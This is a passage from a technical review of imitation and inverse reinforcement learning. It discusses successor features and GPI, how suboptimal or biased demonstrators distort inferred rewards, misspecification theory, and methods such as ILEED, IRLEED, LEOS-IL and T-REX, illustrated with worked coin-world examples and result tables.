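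Their explanation is that practice improves φ, which improves the estimates of the other drivers' successor features. This is plausible, but cloning had no equivalent source of data, so part of the gain may come from seeing more of the environment. The experiment also measured prediction on the same kind of traffic, not whether the inferred preference vectors became more accurate.

### Transfer to new tasks

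The third use of ΨΦ-learning is to switch to a goal that the learner has never had. In CoinGrid, the demonstrators collected either red or green coins, and the learner trained with rewards for only some of the possible goals. Filos and colleagues then gave the learner 0, 1 or 100 episodes to adapt to each of four tasks. It adapts by keeping φ and finding a new w by regression on the new task's rewards. The table gives the average scores, out of a maximum of 1.

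| Method and episodes | Collect both colours | Collect red, avoid green | Collect green, avoid red | Avoid both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQIL, 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| SQIL, 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| SQIL, 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ΨΦ-learning, 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| ΨΦ-learning, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ΨΦ-learning, 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The task of avoiding both colours resembles the preferences (−1,−1) in the coin world. No demonstrator had that goal, but ΨΦ-learning needed only one episode to reach the maximum score. One episode can be enough because the regression estimates only four weights.

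SQIL is a weak baseline in this test because it has no separate preference vector to change and must relearn its policy. A comparison with an agent that has successor features but no demonstrators would have shown how much the demonstrations contributed. The task is also easy for ITD because its features in CoinGrid closely matched the coin colours. In an environment where the features match the rewards less well, one episode might not be enough.

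### GPI with learned successor features in larger environments

Barreto and colleagues had already shown that GPI can work with learned successor features, though their agents learned from rewards instead of demonstrations. One agent moved through four rooms collecting objects whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps, giving 250 tasks in all. Its average return was more than double that of a method that reuses whole policies. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions also improved on the other 8.

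In *Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard*, Carvalho, Saraiva and colleagues (2023) tested GPI in Playroom, a 3D environment where an agent sees only pixels and has to find objects or place one near another. The agent learned the features, successor features and preference vectors from its own rewards on 32 tasks. They then tested whether it could still do these tasks when it used GPI to choose among all 32 learned policies. This should be easy, since one of the policies was trained for each task.

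Some agents still failed. A version that predicted each successor feature as a single number learned to find objects perfectly, but performed terribly when it used GPI for the same tasks. Theorem 2 may explain why. The distance between goals is zero here, but the term ‖w′‖·δ_Ψ remains, and a small error in the successor features can make the policy for another task look better than the right one. An agent that just follows the policy for its own task avoids this problem because it doesn't compare policies.

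Carvalho and colleagues fixed the problem by predicting a probability distribution over the values of each successor feature, and by keeping every preference vector at length 1. Both changes were necessary for GPI to work reliably. Their result suggests that ITD could predict a demonstrator's behaviour well and still recover successor features that do not work with GPI.

Successor features also let the learner change its preferences during a task, which a fixed w does not allow. At each step, a separate network picks a subset of the 32 known preference vectors, and the agent uses GPI to act on their sum. On tasks that required placing three pairs of objects, this agent needed over 100 million fewer frames than competing methods to reach similar performance. No method did well with four pairs, possibly because a single wrong action makes the agent drop what it is carrying.

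## What goes wrong when demonstrators are not near-optimal, and how it shows

GPI can make good use of a bad demonstrator if the learner has accurate successor features. Methods that infer rewards are more sensitive to bad demonstrators, because they assume a demonstrator values what it often does.

Suppose an agent in the coin world has preferences (0.5,1), so it likes green coins twice as much as red ones, but its discount factor is 0.4 instead of 0.9. At S, the red coin is worth 0.5 and the green coin, one step further away, is worth only 0.4, so the agent takes L. At M it goes on, because a green coin now is worth 1 and a red one later is worth only 0.2.

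A learner that assumes exact optimality and a discount of 0.9 infers from the choice at S that w_red is at least 0.9 × w_green, and from the choice at M that w_green is at least 0.9 × w_red. The agent therefore appears to like the coins about equally. If the learner maximises a reward that satisfies both inequalities, it takes the red coin from S and earns 0.5 by the agent's own preferences, when walking on to the green coin would have earned 0.9. More recordings don't correct this error, because they only repeat the same two inequalities.

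Choosing L is a mistake only if we judge the agent by a discount of 0.9, because L is the right choice under the agent's own discount. We can't determine from the agent's choices whether its impatience is a flaw in its planning or part of what it wants, so we have to decide that ourselves.

### Where the error ends up

Most methods use action frequencies, so we assume the agent is soft-optimal under its own discount, with β = 10. It then takes L on 73% of its visits to S and continues from M more than 99.9% of the time.

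A clone that reproduces these frequencies earns about 0.61 from S. Always choosing the most frequent action removed a soft-optimal demonstrator's random mistakes in the earlier case, but here it lowers the return to 0.5, because the action the agent took less often at S was the better one. Some clones cannot reproduce the demonstrator's faults accurately. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies experts whose policy the learner cannot represent, and looks for a policy that does well under any reward in a given class.

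Inverting the choice rule gives value differences of 0.1 at S and 0.8 at M, which are correct by the agent's own discount. The error enters when the learner separates these values into immediate and future reward. If it knows the coin features and assumes a discount of 0.9, it has to solve

w_red − 0.9 × w_green = 0.1 and w_green − 0.9 × w_red = 0.8.

The solution is about (4.32, 4.68), so a red coin appears to be worth 92% as much as a green one, when it is actually worth half as much. Kim and colleagues describe a general tendency of this kind, in which maximum-likelihood methods give high rewards to frequently visited state-action pairs even when visiting them is not optimal.

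Learning successor features for known features avoids this problem, because the learner only has to count coins. The agent nearly always goes on from M, whatever its reasons, so its successor features for R are (0,0.9). A learner with its own preferences (0.5,1) that uses GPI would value R at 0.9 and L at 0.5, so it would take R and do better than the agent it watched.

ITD has no coin counts to start from. It fits ψ·w to the agent's choices and then subtracts 0.9 times the next value to get the reward, although the agent's own values contain only 0.4 times the next value. Ignoring scale and potential shaping, the inferred reward is

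r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) − (0.9 − 0.4) · E[V(s′)],

where V is the agent's own value function. This formula penalises every step in proportion to the value of the state it leads to. L and "on" end the episode, so they keep their rewards of 0.5 and 1. But R gets about −0.5 and "back" about −0.24, as if the agent disliked walking. These penalties are not potential shaping, since a potential that leaves L and "on" unchanged has to be zero at both S and M.

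If this agent is the only demonstrator and ITD has one feature, the penalties become part of that feature. A learner with preferences (0.5,1) would then value R at only four fifths of L, and GPI would lead it to the red coin until its own experience corrected the estimate. If the recordings also include A and B, two features that describe the coins cannot represent a dislike of walking, so the error has to appear in the impatient agent's preference vector. With a third feature, ITD could keep the coin features intact but wrongly infer that the agent dislikes walking.

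| What the learner uses | Action at S | Return from S |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's most frequent action | L | 0.5 |
| Weights inferred for known features | L | 0.5 |
| GPI with ITD's single learned feature | L | 0.5 |
| GPI with successor features for known features | R | 0.9 |

### Is ITD compatible with suboptimal demonstrators?

Filos and colleagues assume that the learner does not know how skilled the demonstrators are, and describe ΨΦ-learning as compatible with suboptimal demonstrations. They test the hypothesis that a ΨΦ-learner should perform at least as well as a standard reinforcement learner when demonstrations are irrelevant, biased or suboptimal. Their experiments with stationary cars on Highway and a random agent in FruitBot support this hypothesis.

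Neither experiment tests whether ITD interprets poor demonstrators correctly, because ITD's model can describe both the parked cars and the random agent. It would infer a preference for standing still even from a car that had broken down. The tests of the inferred rewards used only expert demonstrations, and the proof assumes that experts are soft-optimal.

A harder test would include a driver with a fixed bad habit, such as always braking at green lights. ITD would probably model the habit as a preference. A ΨΦ-learner could still learn to drive well, because it also learns from its own rewards. The claim of compatibility is therefore reasonable for the policy the learner eventually reaches, but it holds for the inferred features and preferences only if the demonstrators' mistakes follow the soft-optimal formula.

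### Random and systematic errors

A learner can average out random errors if it has the right model of them. With β = 10, A takes the wrong turn at S on 13% of its visits. The learner can estimate the value lost by that turn, 0.19, to within about 0.06 from 100 visits and about 0.006 from 10,000. More data also make the estimate of the impatient agent's preferences more precise, but that estimate converges on a ratio of 0.92 instead of 0.5.

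Random errors can also mislead the learner if its noise model is wrong. Suppose a red-coin collector picks the wrong action one time in ten, however much return it loses by doing so. A learner that assumes soft-optimality with β = 10 infers that the wrong turns at S and M each lose 0.22. Weights of (1.16, 0.82) fit this, so the collector appears to value green coins 71% as much as red ones, although it is indifferent to them. Going on from M actually loses 0.9, and the collector does it far more often than the noise model predicts for a loss that large. The learner accounts for this by making the green coin valuable.

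The best policy under these weights is still to collect the red coin, but the weights can rank other policies in the wrong order. For example, a policy that takes L on one in ten visits to S, and otherwise walks to M and back, earns 0.37 under the true weights, while always going for the green coin earns nothing. Under the inferred weights, the first earns 0.43 and the second 0.74. The error also matters if the environment changes. If the red coin were five steps further from S, a learner with the inferred weights would go for the green coin.

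People make many errors that do not average out. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) lists time-inconsistency, loss aversion, forgetfulness, limited planning and false beliefs. Missing features can also cause errors that do not average out. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, notes that features inevitably leave out some of what the expert cared about. A demonstrator may also still be learning. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier methods that model people's uncertainty or suboptimality assume a fixed policy. If the demonstrator improves over time, such a method would fit one set of preferences to a mixture of novice and expert behavior.

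Theoretical work often distinguishes well-specified from misspecified problems, but a well-specified problem can still have a misleading answer. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a problem well-specified if some reward available to the learner has a soft-optimal policy that produces the expert's exact distribution of trajectories. The impatient agent meets this condition because some coin weights, different from its real ones, reproduce its two action frequencies exactly under a discount of 0.9.

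### How much error a choice model can tolerate

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which departures from the assumed choice model leave the inferred reward usable. It assumes unlimited data, so the learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. The learner assumes that a model f maps rewards to policies, but the demonstrator's policy comes from a different model g. If the true reward is R, the learner finds a reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R).

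Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if R̂ is always equivalent to R. They count two rewards as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, under a stricter definition, if they rank all policies in the same order. The table shows which errors each model is robust to.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | None | None |
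| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

The collector who errs one time in ten meets the condition for Boltzmann rationality, so the learner recovers the right optimal policy but ranks other policies wrongly. The impatient agent does not meet the condition because its most frequent action at S is not the best one under a discount of 0.9.

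None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate expect the same of most behavioural models, because most share the ambiguities that cause the problem. For the discount, the ambiguity is potential shaping. Suppose the correct discount is 0.89, but the learner assumes 0.9 when it infers A's reward. It could infer rewards of 1 for L, 90 for R, and −100 for both "on" and "back". With a discount of 0.9, these are a shaped version of A's true reward, so they explain its behaviour perfectly. With a discount of 0.89, each trip to M and back earns 90 − 0.89 × 100 = 1. Walking back and forth for ever is then worth 4.8, and the learner never picks up a coin. An error of 0.01 in the discount is enough because A's behaviour does not limit the size of the shaping.

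Knowing the features prevents this failure, since no combination of coin weights gives R a reward of 90. In a more extreme example from Skalse and Abate, the learner knows that only one transition in the environment has any reward. A wrong discount may then do no harm, because the discount no longer affects which policies are optimal.

The 2022 analysis treats rewards as either equivalent or different, so it cannot distinguish a small error from a large one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead uses a measure of distance between rewards. The ordinary distance would be misleading, because rewards for opposite goals can be close together and rewards for the same goal can be far apart.

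Skalse and Abate compare rewards using a distance called STARC. It replaces each reward with the shortest version that differs from it only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the expected reward. It then scales both versions to length 1 and halves the distance between them. The result runs from 0 to 1, and is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

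*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) also finds that small biases chosen by an adversary can cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward, but it identifies assumptions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the human. Experiments on simulated and human data support this result. Skalse and Abate object that the result uses ordinary Euclidean distance, assumes a single best-fitting reward, and relies on a mathematical condition that may not hold in typical problems.

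Both sides have a point, and the coin world suggests that the relevant result depends on whether the features are known. With known features, only one pair of weights fits the impatient agent, and an error in either measured value difference changes those weights by at most about five times the size of the error. Improving the model of the agent therefore improves the inferred reward. With unknown features, many rewards fit equally well, and some fail badly after a tiny change in the discount. This second case applies to ITD unless the learner's own rewards or other knowledge restrict its features.

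### Separating rationality from reward

Could the learner infer the demonstrator's choice model and reward together? Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour alone does not determine either. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. Even if the learner knows the person's policy exactly, many combinations of planner and reward produce it. Demonstrator A, for instance, could be any of these agents:

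- An agent with no preferences whose planner always produces A's behaviour, whatever the reward.
- A short-sighted agent that gets a reward of 1 for each action A takes and nothing for any other action.
- An agent that hates red coins and always chooses the worst possible action.

Watching A in other environments would not rule out the last explanation, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment. Choosing the wrong explanation can lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that, for any policy, there is some reward under which the policy's loss is at least half of the largest loss possible.

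A learner that preferred simple explanations would favour the wrong ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A planner that always produces A's behaviour needs little more than a description of that behaviour, which any correct explanation must contain anyway. Reversing the planner and reward adds only two minus signs. A realistic description of a person is longer because it has to specify how strongly each bias acts. In one experiment, seeing irrelevant digits changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

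This last step is less certain than the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann offer qualitative arguments that realistic explanations are complex, and acknowledge that a program's length depends on the programming language. But in any reasonable language, simplicity cannot distinguish a reward from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which rewards are likely. One such assumption is that an impatient agent's discount is a flaw. They do not think the problem is hopeless, because people routinely make such judgements about each other and often agree.

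*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) explores whether a learner can infer the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two assumptions that make this approach possible. The learner can train on examples where it already knows the reward, or it can start with a noisily rational planner and adjust it to fit the behaviour.

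Known rewards would solve the problem in the coin world. If the learner knows that the coins are worth 0.5 and 1 to the impatient agent, and that β = 10, it can infer a discount of 0.4 from the agent's choices at S and then use this discount to infer the agent's preferences elsewhere. Starting from a noisily rational planner would not help, because a planner with a discount of 0.9 already fits the agent's choices perfectly and nothing in the data would make the learner change it.

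With the right model of the demonstrator, biases can even make preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example where a rational person would move away from a hole regardless of their preferences, but an optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals what they want.

### Checking predictions on new episodes

In practice, we rarely know the true reward or planner, but we can look for signs that the inferred ones are wrong. A simple check is to hold back some episodes and compare the predicted action frequencies with the recorded ones in each state, since an average over all states can hide local errors. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested a conventional method on a simulated navigation task where the demonstrator's choice of left or right depended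 on something the learner could not see. The method predicted nearly every action correctly in most of the environment, but only 68% in the region where the demonstrator chose which way to go. The accuracy of about 80% that Filos and colleagues report for ITD on Roundabout is an average over all states, so it could hide similar errors.

A learner can predict a demonstrator's choices well and still infer the wrong preferences, because a consistent mistake is easy to predict. The impatient agent passes the prediction test because two coin weights can fit its two frequencies exactly. The test is more informative when there are many more choices to predict than weights to fit. If the learner can use any reward, it can fit any policy that gives every action nonzero probability.

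### Training a new agent on the recovered reward

Another check is to train a new agent on the recovered reward and watch what it does. If the demonstrator only made random mistakes, the new agent should behave like the demonstrator, but more consistently. Strange behaviour, such as walking endlessly between S and M, suggests that the reward is wrong.

This check can miss errors that the new agent shares with the demonstrator. With the weights (4.32, 4.68), the new agent takes L at S and goes on from M, as the impatient agent usually does. We would need to know the true reward, as Filos and colleagues did in their simulations, to discover that the new agent earns 0.5 instead of 0.9. Poor performance may also come from failed training rather than a wrong reward.

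### Changing the environment

If we can watch the demonstrator in a changed environment, we can check whether the recovered reward still predicts its behaviour. Suppose we put each coin at the end of its own corridor, so that the agent needs three actions to reach either one. The impatient agent now cares little about the difference between the coins and heads for the green one 69% of the time, but the weights (4.32, 4.68), with a discount of 0.9, predict 95%. A different change might not reveal the error. If both coins were within immediate reach, the agent would take the green one 99% of the time and the prediction would be 98%, so it would take hundreds of episodes to tell the two rates apart.

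*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee for imperfect experts whose behaviour is soft-optimal for a reward close to their true one. The recovered reward then transfers about as well as the expert performs, with an additional loss equal to the expert's largest suboptimality gap across the environments. A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the reward. The guarantee does not cover the impatient agent, because the weights that explain its behaviour in the original world do not explain its behaviour in the corridors.

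We cannot tell from a failed prediction what went wrong, because the demonstrator may be unfamiliar with the new environment and make mistakes it would not normally make. Nor can we infer what the demonstrator wants from a successful prediction, since an agent that hates red coins and plans as badly as possible would behave like A in every environment.

### Checking what the demonstrator could see

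Sometimes a demonstrator looks incompetent because the recordings leave out information that the demonstrator used. In an example from Benac and colleagues, doctors choose between two treatments according to blood pressure. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure and receive treatment A, and the rest receive B. If the dataset does not include blood pressure, a conventional learner may infer that B is better for everyone and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time. The resulting policy would give the wrong treatment to every patient with low blood pressure.

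Benac and colleagues estimate how much missing information would be needed to explain the behaviour. Their method first fits an ordinary reward to the recorded data. It then freezes this reward and adds adjustments for each episode, but only in certain parts of the state space. A penalty keeps the adjustments small, so their total size indicates how much information may be missing. The table shows how accurately each version matched the experts' actions. For the navigation tasks, it covers only the regions where the hidden information mattered.

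| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one decision | 68% | 100% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two linked decisions | 60% | 98% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two independent decisions | 59% | 97% | 2.7 |
| Intensive care, all recorded features | 63% | 89% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time only | 55% | 90% | 13.66 |

The sizes of the adjustments make sense in the navigation tasks. Two linked decisions needed no larger adjustments than one decision because a single hidden variable determined both, while two independent decisions needed adjustments more than twice as large. In the intensive care data, which record how clinicians treated low blood pressure, adding clinical measurements reduced the adjustments by more than half.

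The method assumes that the experts are near-optimal, so we cannot use it to check whether they are. It would attribute even a doctor's real mistakes to missing information. The method fits each episode's adjustments to the actions in that same episode, so the improvement in accuracy is not evidence of hidden information. The adjustments that remain in the intensive care data could reflect unrecorded bedside observations or inconsistent treatment.

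Comparing several decisions in the same episode can help show whether a demonstrator's mistakes are random. If they are, an error at one junction should not predict the choice at the next. In the task with linked decisions, the demonstrator always went left twice or right twice, which random mistakes would not explain. But a lasting habit could produce the same pattern, so someone still has to ask the demonstrators what they were looking at.

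## Estimating skill or ranking demonstrations when quality varies

If several demonstrators pursue the same goal with different skill, a learner can compare their behaviour, which it can't do with a single poor demonstrator. The demonstrators should differ most where some of them make mistakes. Researchers have used these differences to learn policies that are better than the average demonstration, and sometimes better than the best one. These methods don't require every demonstrator to be near-optimal, but each makes some other assumption instead.

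### Skill that depends on the demonstrator and the state

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that all demonstrators aim at the same optimal policy π* and that their mistakes are uniformly random. Their method, ILEED, models demonstrator i as

π_i(a|s) = ρ_i(s) · π*(a|s) + (1 − ρ_i(s)) / |A|,

where |A| is the number of actions and ρ_i(s) is the demonstrator's expertise in state s. An expertise of 1 means following the optimal policy, and 0 means acting at random. For continuous actions, lower expertise means a wider spread around the optimal ones.

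Expertise is the logistic function of u(s)·ω_i, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The vector u(s) describes the skills that a state requires, and ω_i describes how good demonstrator i is at each. A driver can therefore be an expert on motorways and a novice at parking.

The learner knows who made each recording but not how skilled anyone is. It repeats three steps:

1. Compute each demonstrator's expertise in each recorded state from the current vectors.
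2. Mix the current estimate of π* with random choice, in proportion to that expertise, to predict the recorded actions.
3. Adjust π*, u and ω together to reduce the log loss.

Suppose two red-coin collectors take L at S on 95% and 65% of their visits. If L is always the right choice there, their expertise is 0.9 and 0.3. ILEED can then learn to take L every time, while a policy cloned from equal numbers of their choices would take L 80% of the time.

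The same frequencies also fit an optimal policy that takes L only 95% of the time, with expertise of 1 and 1/3. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the learner can recover the exact optimal policy if it knows the true u, every demonstrator explores every state, and the states are suitably related. Each state's vector must be a weighted sum of other states' vectors, which links a demonstrator's expertise in those states. A false solution must rescale expertise in each state while preserving this link for every demonstrator, which is harder with more demonstrators. But if expertise is the same in every state, rescaling it equally everywhere preserves the link, so the guarantee does not apply.

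Despite this ambiguity, a learner that always takes the most probable action in each state will still act optimally. Rescaling moves the probabilities of all actions in a state towards or away from equality in the same proportion, so the most probable action stays the same. But with unlimited data, a plain clone of the pooled recordings would also act optimally. If ILEED's noise model is correct, its main advantage over such a clone is that it should need less data, because it gives more weight to skilled demonstrators.

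### ILEED on simulated and human demonstrations

In simulated tests, Beliaev and colleagues made ten demonstrators by mixing a trained policy with random actions, which is exactly the noise ILEED assumes. On a grid with obstacles, where only one of the ten was competent, ILEED scored 0.91 and cloning scored 0.18. When all ten followed the trained policy 99% of the time, ILEED still scored higher, with 0.94 against 0.63. Some of ILEED's lead must therefore come from something other than distinguishing good demonstrators from bad ones.

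In another test, three different tasks came one after another, and each of three demonstrators was an expert in one of them. When the demonstrators followed the trained policy on only 10% of their steps in the other two tasks, ILEED scored 0.80 and the best demonstrator 0.58. When they followed it on half of those steps, the best demonstrator scored slightly higher than ILEED, 0.90 to 0.86.

The human data came from six people who controlled a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Over seven combinations of these recordings, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for a cloning method whose network has a memory. With only the two least skilled people, ILEED succeeded 46.7% of the time and the cloning method 39.3%. With all six, both methods reached 78.0%. This tie is surprising because the full dataset has the widest range of skill, which should give ILEED its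 largest advantage.

Beliaev and colleagues also sorted chess players into five groups by rating and applied ILEED to their endgames. Its estimates of expertise put all five groups in the right order, rising from 0.921 for the weakest to 0.933 for the strongest. The test shows that ILEED can rank large groups of players, but not that it can rank individuals.

### When a different goal looks like low skill

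ILEED cannot represent a demonstrator who is good at something else. Suppose it learns from equal numbers of episodes by A and B, which start equally often from S and M. Two thirds of the recorded choices at S are A's, because A reaches S in every episode and B is there only in the half that start there. The loss is therefore lowest if A is the expert at S and B chooses at random there. At M, the roles are reversed. ILEED would learn to take L at S and go on from M, which means taking whichever coin is closer, and would rate each demonstrator as expert in half of the task. In fact, both demonstrators are perfect at what they are trying to do, and neither is trying to take the closer coin.

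If demonstrators A and B pursue different goals and ILEED gives each a single level of skill, it can treat only one of them as skilled. With more recordings from A, B would look like an agent that acts at random. The demonstrators therefore have to be sorted by goal before ILEED estimates their skill.

### Adding a bias to each demonstrator's reward

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, allow for demonstrators who misjudge what is valuable. In their method, IRLEED, demonstrator i acts on the reward

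r_i(s,a) = φ(s,a) · (w + b_i),

where w is the preference vector of the common goal and b_i is the demonstrator's bias. The demonstrator is soft-optimal for this reward in the maximum-entropy sense, with its own precision β_i. In ILEED, by contrast, all wrong actions are equally likely, whatever they cost.

Let g_i be demonstrator i's recorded feature totals minus the totals that the current model predicts for it. Each round of fitting has three steps:

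1. Compute each demonstrator's soft-optimal policy from the current w, b_i and β_i.
2. Use the environment or a model of it to find the policy's feature totals, and subtract them from the recorded ones to get g_i.
3. Move b_i in the direction β_i g_i, w in the direction Σ β_i g_i, and β_i in the direction (w + b_i)·g_i.

The first update makes each model match its own demonstrator. The second moves the shared goal towards what the demonstrators have in common, with more weight on the precise ones. The third raises a demonstrator's precision if its recordings earn more reward, as that demonstrator perceives it, than the model predicts.

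The likelihood cannot separate the common goal w from the biases b_i, because adding any vector to w and subtracting it from every b_i leaves all the policies unchanged. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that they cannot guarantee recovery of the true reward, and that the learner could set w to zero and explain all the demonstrators' behaviour by bias alone. Their practical version uses neural networks for the rewards and penalises large biases. In the linear case, a penalty on the squared length of the biases makes w the average of the demonstrators' perceived preferences. IRLEED then assumes that the biases cancel out, instead of assuming that the demonstrators are near-optimal.

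This is Noothigattu and colleagues' model of like-minded teachers, except that the teachers here are soft-optimal instead of optimal. It is reasonable if some red-coin collectors overrate green coins and others underrate them by the same amount. But if every demonstrator is like the impatient agent of the previous section, the shared reward will overvalue red coins just as that agent's inferred weights did, because all the biases can be zero.

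IRLEED did well when its assumptions held. In a grid world, Beliaev and Pedarsani simulated five demonstrators from IRLEED's own model, with random biases and precisions, and IRLEED's policies earned 30.3% more on average than those of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. They also tested it on landing a simulated spacecraft, using three demonstrators with low precision and low accuracy. When the learner could practise, IRLEED earned 1.28 times the best demonstrator's return, while IQ-Learn earned 0.68 times. When both methods learned only from recordings of high-quality demonstrations, they performed almost equally well.

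The only human data were recordings of skilled players on two Atari games, which Beliaev and Pedarsani combined with demonstrations by a trained agent. Adding the recordings raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 on Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 on Q*bert, although training on the recordings alone produced very poor policies. The recordings differed from the agent's demonstrations in colours and frame rate as well as in play, so these results are weak evidence of whether IRLEED can estimate human skill.

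### A mixture of good and bad behaviour

Demonstrators' mistakes are often neither random nor the result of a bias in their reward. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, allow bad behaviour to have any pattern, but assume that all demonstrators share the same pattern. If d* is the occupancy measure of an optimal policy and d_sub that of an unknown suboptimal one, demonstrator i's recorded steps follow

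d_i(s,a) = α_i d*(s,a) + (1 − α_i) d_sub(s,a).

The demonstrators differ only in α_i, the share of their steps that are optimal. These shares must vary, or all the recordings would look alike.

Their method, LEOS-IL, finds good steps by learning to predict who took them. Suppose there are equal amounts of data from two demonstrators, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1. If a step is optimal, there is a 90% chance that it came from the first. If it is suboptimal, the chance is 10%. A step that is optimal with probability p therefore came from the first demonstrator with probability

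0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

If a classifier gives this demonstrator a probability of 0.7, p must be 0.75. A step that both take equally often gets p = 0.5 whether it is good or bad, so p does not identify mistakes that everyone makes at the same rate.

In practice the learner doesn't know the shares, so it estimates them along with the scores:

1. Start with random shares between 0.1 and 0.9.
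2. Train a network to give each step a score p, so that the scores and the current shares predict who took each step.
3. Set each demonstrator's share to the fraction of its steps with a score above 0.5, and return to step 2.
4. Start again if the final shares are nearly identical.
5. Ask an expert about five steps, and reverse all the scores and shares if most of the labels are wrong.

The last step is necessary because the equation for d_i stays the same if we swap d* with d_sub and α_i with 1 − α_i. We can therefore use the recordings to separate two kinds of behaviour, but not to identify which is good. ILEED avoids this problem by assuming that bad behaviour is random. But the expert's answers cannot correct the mistake of treating a difference in goals as a difference in skill. If some demonstrators collect red coins and others collect green ones, an expert who likes red coins would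 label every green-coin collector a bad demonstrator.

The method also assumes that some state-action pairs are certainly optimal and others certainly suboptimal. Otherwise, different pairs of behaviours could produce the same mixtures.

### From scores to a policy

LEOS-IL then trains a policy by reinforcement learning, with −log(1 − p) as the reward for each step. Even perfect scores do not guarantee an optimal policy, because a learner can take many high-scoring steps without doing the task. In the coin world, suppose L and "back" both get a reward of 1 because they are A's usual actions, and R gets 0. Taking L from S gives a discounted return of 1, while walking to M and back forever gives 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.7, without ever picking up a coin.

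Pan and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring policy is optimal if, for every policy π that the learner could adopt,

Σ d_π(s,a)² r(s,a) / d*(s,a) ≤ Σ d*(s,a) r(s,a),

where r is the reward computed from the scores, d_π is the policy's occupancy measure, and both sums cover the steps that the optimal policy takes. The left side is large for a policy that repeats a few of these steps much more often than the optimal policy does, so the condition excludes the endless walk. The proof also requires exact scores, recordings that cover everything the learner might do, and the same total occupancy for all policies.

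LEOS-IL keeps updating the scoring network during training. It treats the learner's own steps as suboptimal, which lowers the scores of steps the learner repeats too often. It also regularly reselects the highest-scoring recorded steps as examples of good behaviour. It stops changing this set once the selection settles, because a competent learner's steps become hard to tell from good ones.

In the hardest tests, only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's steps were optimal. The table gives average returns over five runs in which the learner controlled simulated bodies. The last column shows returns for GAIL trained only on the optimal steps, which a real learner could not identify in advance.

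| Task | Cloning | ILEED | GAIL, all steps | LEOS-IL | GAIL, optimal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,473 | 1,377 | 1,440 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,754 | 3,768 | 3,163 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 28 | 34 | 37 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker | 437 | 605 | 738 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

These are large improvements, but the tests favour LEOS-IL. Pan and colleagues built every dataset by mixing steps from a fully trained policy and an early version of it, so the data match LEOS-IL's model exactly. LEOS-IL was also trained by interacting with the simulator, while behavioural cloning and ILEED were not.

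Pan and colleagues also gave LEOS-IL information about the quality of the data by setting the size of its set of good examples to the true proportion of optimal steps, 10%. When they raised it to 20% on Ant, the return fell from 5,932 to 1,757. Anyone applying the method to real recordings would have to guess this proportion, and a low guess would be better than a high one.

The first stage alone was less reliable when skill varied little. With shares between 0.1 and 0.9, its estimates were almost perfect. With shares between 0.05 and 0.15, it overestimated every demonstrator, and on Walker only 43% of the steps it labelled optimal really were. This figure rose to 92% after the online updates.

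### Learning a reward from a ranking

A person can rank the demonstrations so that the learner doesn't have to estimate skill. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the demonstrations come with an approximately correct ranking, although they may all be poor. Its method, T-REX, fits a reward that explains the ranking, and needs only the recorded states, not the actions.

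If R(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ under the current estimate, the probability that τ_j ranks above τ_i is

P(τ_j better than τ_i) = exp(R(τ_j)) / [exp(R(τ_i)) + exp(R(τ_j))].

The learner adjusts the reward to make the given ranking as probable as possible, and then trains a policy on it by reinforcement learning.

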